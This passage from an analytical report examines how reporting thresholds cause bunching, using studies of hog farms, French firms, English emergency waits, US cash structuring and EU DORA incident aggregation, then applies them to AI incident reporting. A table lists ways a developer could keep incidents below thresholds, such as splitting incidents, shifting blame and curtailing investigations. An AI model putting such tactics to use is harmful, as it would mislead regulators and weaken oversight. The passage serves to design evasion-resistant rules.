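Researchers can't observe how large each farm would have been without the rule. They estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the number of farms at sizes well away from the threshold, then extending the curve across the gap. Here is an invented example:

| Animals | Farms expected from the curve | Farms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 to 2,399 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
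| 2,400 to 2,499 | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| 2,500 to 2,599 | 48 | 33 | −15 |
| 2,600 to 2,699 | 46 | 36 | −10 |
| 2,700 to 2,799 | 44 | 39 | −5 |
| 2,800 to 2,899 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

There are 30 more farms than expected just below the threshold and 30 fewer above it. The curve predicts 138 farms with between 2,500 and 2,799 animals, so about 22% of them seem to have moved below the threshold. The rest may have found it too expensive to shrink, or may have ignored the rule.

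The estimate depends on the curve being right in the range where researchers can't check it. It also assumes that the threshold has no effect on farms further away. Round numbers can also distort the estimate, because people like to build barns for 2,000 or 2,500 animals regardless of the law. Data from before the rule help, since they would already show a habit of choosing round numbers.

### Real changes, altered records and splitting

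The 30 farmers may really have kept fewer animals. Some may instead have kept 2,600 and registered 2,499. A farmer with 4,000 animals could also have registered two farms of 2,000. In each case, a regulator who sees only registered sizes finds too few farms above the threshold.

An independent measurement can separate real changes from altered records. If an inspector counts 2,600 animals on a farm that reported fewer, the record is false. But when an owner splits a large farm, one large farm disappears from the data and two small ones appear, possibly far below the threshold, so the extra farms below the threshold outnumber the missing ones above it. A method that assumes the two numbers are equal can then misjudge how many people responded to the threshold.

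### Hog farms with fewer than 2,500 animals

Federal water-pollution rules in the United States set the threshold for large hog farms at 2,500 animals of at least 55 pounds each. Before 2003, a farm above that size could avoid needing a permit by claiming it would discharge waste only in a major storm. The Environmental Protection Agency then required all farms above the threshold to apply for a permit and limit how much manure they spread on land.

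*Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) compared farm sizes in the agricultural censuses of 2002 and 2007. In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly across the threshold of 2,500 animals. By 2007 there was a sharp break at the threshold, and an estimated 8% of the potentially regulated farms near it had avoided regulation by staying just below it. In some states the share reached 23%.

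The comparison makes a preference for round numbers an unlikely explanation, because the threshold stayed the same while the duties attached to it grew. False records are also less likely than in permit applications, since farmers gave these figures to a statistical census rather than to the pollution regulator. The published version of the research, *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), attributes most of the avoidance, all of which was legal, to new farms that started just below the threshold. Planning a smaller barn is presumably cheaper than emptying part of an existing one.

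In a later study, *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality*, Chen, Lade and colleagues (2024) matched records of Iowa's hog farms with water pollution monitors downstream. Ammonia fell by 6 to 9 percentage points downstream of the large, regulated farms, but phosphorus did not fall. Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt. Because mid-sized farms had become more numerous relative to large ones, the researchers estimated that the regulation had little discernible effect on overall water quality.

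Mid-sized farms may have multiplied for other reasons too, so the threshold may not have caused all of the pollution downstream of them. But a regulator who monitored only the large farms would have seen a success.

### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws, including duties to set up committees that represent workers, apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer above. They estimated that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

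They put the loss to the economy much higher than that figure might suggest, at 3.4% of GDP in their main estimate, partly because the laws discourage productive firms from growing. The estimate depends on how easily wages adjust, and falls to 1.3% if wages are fully flexible. The bunching is visible in the data, but the loss is estimated using a model of how firms would behave without the laws.

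Some of the firms that declared 49 employees may have had more. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2022) compared firms' declared headcounts with payroll records and found much weaker bunching in the payroll records. This suggests that many firms under-reported their workforce rather than limiting it. If so, the threshold held back growth less than it appears to from the declared headcounts, but the law protected fewer workers than it should have.

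### Emergency patients at four hours

England's hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed this target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment of $140 for treating a patient. Managers could also lose their jobs over long waits.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, analysed 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. They counted patients in 10-minute intervals and fitted a curve to the counts for waits shorter than 180 minutes or longer than 400. They chose the 180-minute limit by eye and calculated the 400-minute limit so that the number of extra patients just before four hours matched the number missing afterwards.

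There was a very large spike just before four hours. The researchers estimated that the target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those whose waits it brought from over the limit to under it. Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. About 2% of all emergency patients died within 30 days, and a 14% fall from that rate would be roughly 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 visits, although the affected patients were not average.

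Doctors also responded in ways that did less for patients. They ordered more tests and admitted more people, some apparently just to meet the target, and government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. The researchers attribute the lower death rate to shorter waits rather than to the extra admissions, because the effect on deaths varied with how ill patients were, as did the reduction in waiting. The effect on deaths did not vary with how crowded the wards were, although crowding strongly affected admissions.

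Hospitals could have faked the waiting times instead. To test this, Gruber and colleagues looked at the last digit of each recorded wait. In honest records, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. The pattern suggested that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. They also point out that 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, which would be odd if hospitals could easily have changed the records.

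The estimate of lives saved is less certain than the spike. The researchers had no data from before the target, so they had to assume that the patients moved forward were typical of those who would otherwise have waited longer than four hours. Age and other recorded characteristics support this, but doctors may have noticed differences the records don't include.

The hospital study is a useful contrast to the other two. Shorter waits are good for patients, so a hospital that got below the threshold honestly was doing what the government wanted. A smaller hog farm, however, isn't necessarily cleaner per animal.

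### Thresholds based on harm

Bunching just below a harm threshold would be more suspicious than bunching just below a threshold for farm size. Farmers choose how many animals to keep, and hospitals can treat people faster, but a company that makes accidents less likely or less severe can rarely aim for 49 deaths instead of 51. After an accident, most of the harm has already happened, but the company can still change how it counts that harm.

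US rules on medical data breaches are a closer comparison. A hospital or insurer must notify the federal health department within 60 days of discovering a breach that affects 500 or more people, and the department lists these breaches publicly. The organisation can report smaller breaches once a year. It therefore has a reason to keep the count below 500, and some room to decide whose records an intruder probably saw.

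The public list is poorly suited to detecting bunching, though, because it leaves out breaches below 500. Also, organisations that don't yet know how many people a breach affected often enter 500 or 501 as a placeholder, which creates a spike on the unfavourable side of the threshold that doesn't reflect the true size of the breaches. The department could run a better test using its records of smaller breaches and the final counts.

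### Cash reports and the crime of splitting

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so that investigators can look for money laundering. A customer could easily avoid this by making several smaller deposits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must therefore treat several cash transactions as one if:

- it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person
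- they come to more than $10,000 in cash paid in, or more than $10,000 in cash taken out
- they fall on the same business day

The bank's domestic branches count as one, and deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day.

| Transactions by one customer, all known to the bank | Report due? |
|---|---|
| $6,000 paid in at one branch and $5,000 at another on Tuesday | Yes, $11,000 |
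| $6,000 paid in over the weekend and $5,000 on Monday | Yes, both count as Monday |
| $6,000 paid in and $5,000 taken out on Tuesday | No, the rule adds them separately |
| $6,000 paid in on Tuesday and $5,000 on Wednesday | No, different days |

The condition about knowledge can be the hardest to apply. *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, from FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, describes a customer who takes $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both. As the rule is worded, the company's knowledge should be enough to require a report. If the company kept such poor records that it didn't know either, no report would be due under this rule.

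The bank does not have to add up deposits on different days, but a customer who splits them to avoid a report commits a crime. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who structures transactions, tries to, or helps someone else do so "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or if the splitting was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

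The bank can add up a day's cash without asking why the customer paid it in, but this misses deposits spread over a longer period. The criminal law covers those too, though a prosecutor has to prove the customer's purpose. A shopkeeper who pays in $9,000 every Friday because that is what the shop takes in a week has done nothing wrong, while one who does it to avoid reports has committed a crime, even though their bank records could look identical.

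Banks deal with this uncertainty by reporting many customers. The American Banker opinion piece *It's time to do away with the obsolete currency transaction report* cites more than 500,000 reports of suspected splitting in one year and argues that law enforcement rarely responds to them. The piece opposes the whole system, so its judgement of the reports' value is less reliable than the count. Still, a rule against splitting clearly adds a lot of paperwork.

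Inflation has added to the number of cash reports. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by GAO, Congress's audit agency, notes that the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Banks and other institutions filed about 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and the yearly number has grown by about 62% since 2002. Law enforcement agencies used only a small portion of the reports in the period GAO reviewed.

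GAO suggested raising the threshold or exempting more transactions, based on an analysis of which reports investigators rarely open. It also wanted the Treasury to simplify and clarify the rule for adding up a day's transactions, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024).

Members of Congress from both parties pressed for a higher threshold in July 2026 (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). By September the Treasury was considering one, and was also thinking of taking into account how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). A higher threshold would reduce the number of reports, but it would also let people who split their cash deposit larger sums at a time.

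### Recurring incidents in European finance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. They must report "major" computing incidents, and several smaller incidents can count together as one major incident. This aggregation rule applies even without proof that someone was trying to avoid a report.

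The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out the details. An incident is major if it affects critical services and also either involves a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses, or meets at least two of these conditions:

- it affects more than 100,000 clients, more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or a similarly large share of transactions or business partners
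- it lasts more than 24 hours, or stops an important service for more than 2 hours
- it affects two or more EU countries
- it costs the company more than €100,000
- it harms the company's data badly enough to affect its business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements
- it affects the company's reputation, for example through media coverage or repeated complaints

Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Companies must check for such groups every month. The smallest companies and some other types of company are exempt from this aggregation rule.

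Suppose a payment app with a million users crashes three times in five months because of the same software fault.

| | Each crash | Three crashes together | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients affected | 40,000 | 120,000, if all are different people | More than 100,000, or 10% |
| Time out of service | 1 hour | 3 hours | More than 2 hours |
| Cost | €40,000 | €120,000 | More than €100,000 |

No single crash meets any of the conditions. Together they meet three, so the company has to report them as one major incident. If each crash affected the same 40,000 people, the number of clients would stay below the threshold, and the result would depend on whether hours of downtime add up the way euros do. The regulation requires the incidents to meet the criteria "collectively" but gives no method for adding them.

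The rule leaves room for judgement in other ways. A company that investigates briefly might record two causes for crashes that a longer investigation would trace to one. The word "apparent" partly guards against this, since the company can't refuse to group incidents merely because it hasn't yet proved the cause. Two crashes seven months apart also fall outside the period, even if they are obviously connected.

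DORA's first year of results provides little evidence about the aggregation rule. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per company, but does not show how many were major only because companies had grouped smaller ones. The count also excludes about 15% of the incidents companies had notified, because their final reports had not arrived by February 2026.

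The figures show how much the total depends on what counts as one incident. Each company reports a major incident separately, even when the same failure affected several companies, so one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports. DORA groups repeated failures inside one company, but its yearly count doesn't combine different companies' reports of the same failure. The authorities therefore warn against treating the number of incidents as a measure of risk.

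The reports were also inconsistent. One company applied the criteria differently for a long period, which raised the count for its whole sector, and the authorities suspect that banks under-reported incidents involving payments. Almost 40% of major incidents had no reported costs, and about 15% had the cost field left blank. Some companies had probably left out the time their own staff spent on the incident, although the rules include it. These incidents counted as major for other reasons, but a rule based on cost alone would have missed many of them, whether or not anyone meant to hide anything.

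### What an AI developer could shift

The farm and firm studies apply most directly to AI thresholds for computing power and revenue. A developer decides how much computation to use for training, and could stop just short of 10²⁶ operations, as a farmer can stop at 2,499 hogs. Harm is harder to control, but a developer has a good deal of influence over how it is counted.

| What the developer decides | How it could keep an event below a threshold | What would make this harder |
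|---|---|---|
| Where an incident ends | Treat one hacking campaign that does $1.3 billion of damage to five companies as five incidents of $260 million | An aggregation rule based on root cause |
| What caused the harm | Blame a user's mistake or another company's software | Outside investigators with access to the logs |
| When it discovered the event | Start the clock when lawyers confirm the facts, instead of when an engineer first notices | A final deadline that does not depend on classification |
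| How far to investigate | Stop searching once it has found a few harmless cases | A required minimum search, and a duty to keep logs |

DORA has a deadline of the kind in the third row. A company must notify the authorities within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and in any case within 24 hours of learning of it, so it gains little by delaying the classification. A late discovery date delays a report but does not usually remove the duty to report, so it matters less than the other three choices.

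A developer would find it hard to misreport how many people died, because hospitals, coroners and families have their own records. A company that reported 49 deaths when there were 51 could easily be caught. It could still dispute whether its model contributed to each death. With an EU-style threshold of one death, almost the whole argument would be about causation.

Even with an aggregation rule, a developer could still dispute which cases share a cause. Suppose California, whose law has no such rule, adopted DORA's six-month period and kept its own threshold of more than 50 deaths. Event B, with 3 deaths in each of 40 evenly spaced cases over a year, would cross the threshold at the 17th case, after about five months. But if the developer attributed half of the cases to a second flaw, neither group would cross the threshold, because each would include only about 30 deaths in any six months.

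The incentive to do this may be weaker than it appears from the numbers, because filing a report in California takes little paperwork and failing to file one risks a fine. But a report could lead to an investigation or a lawsuit that costs far more. Staying below the threshold is also cheap for a developer, which saves money by cutting an investigation short, whereas a farmer has to give up income from hogs to avoid a permit. In the cliff model, c can therefore be close to zero or even negative, so even a small B could be enough of an incentive.

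Although a developer could avoid a severity threshold by splitting a series of failures into small incidents, some companies might prefer to merge incidents so that they have fewer to report. The pelvic mesh manufacturer's single report for more than a thousand patients lowered its incident count in this way.

### Evidence from AI companies

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much a developer can decide, but it does not show that OpenAI was trying to stay below a threshold. OpenAI limited the outside investigation in ways that could have hidden other reportable events, but it had already disclosed the break-in, and the investigators still found the faked logs that make California's deception clause relevant. Anthropic searched its own test logs and published what it found, which was more than California's law required.

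Companies' descriptions of automated car crashes may obscure when the automated car hit another vehicle. When the points of contact showed that it had, Jang's AI classifier usually failed to identify this from the company's written description. Some descriptions may have been slanted and others just vague. Whether a company must report some minor crashes now depends on who hit whom, so an unclear description can matter more than it used to.

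Bunching estimates need many events and a scale on which to measure them, so they work poorly for most AI incidents. Few events will cause close to a billion dollars in damage, and "materially increased" risk has no units. Evidence that a developer avoided these thresholds would more likely come from internal documents, whistleblowers or an audit.

Robotaxi crashes are common enough to test statistically whether a reporting threshold affects repair estimates. When another vehicle hits an automated car, the company has to report a minor crash only if the damage exceeds $1,000, but when the automated car does the hitting, the company has to report it whatever the damage. If repair estimates just above $1,000 were unusually rare in the first group but not in the second, the threshold would be a likely reason. Researchers would need the actual estimates, including some from crashes that companies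 no longer have to report.
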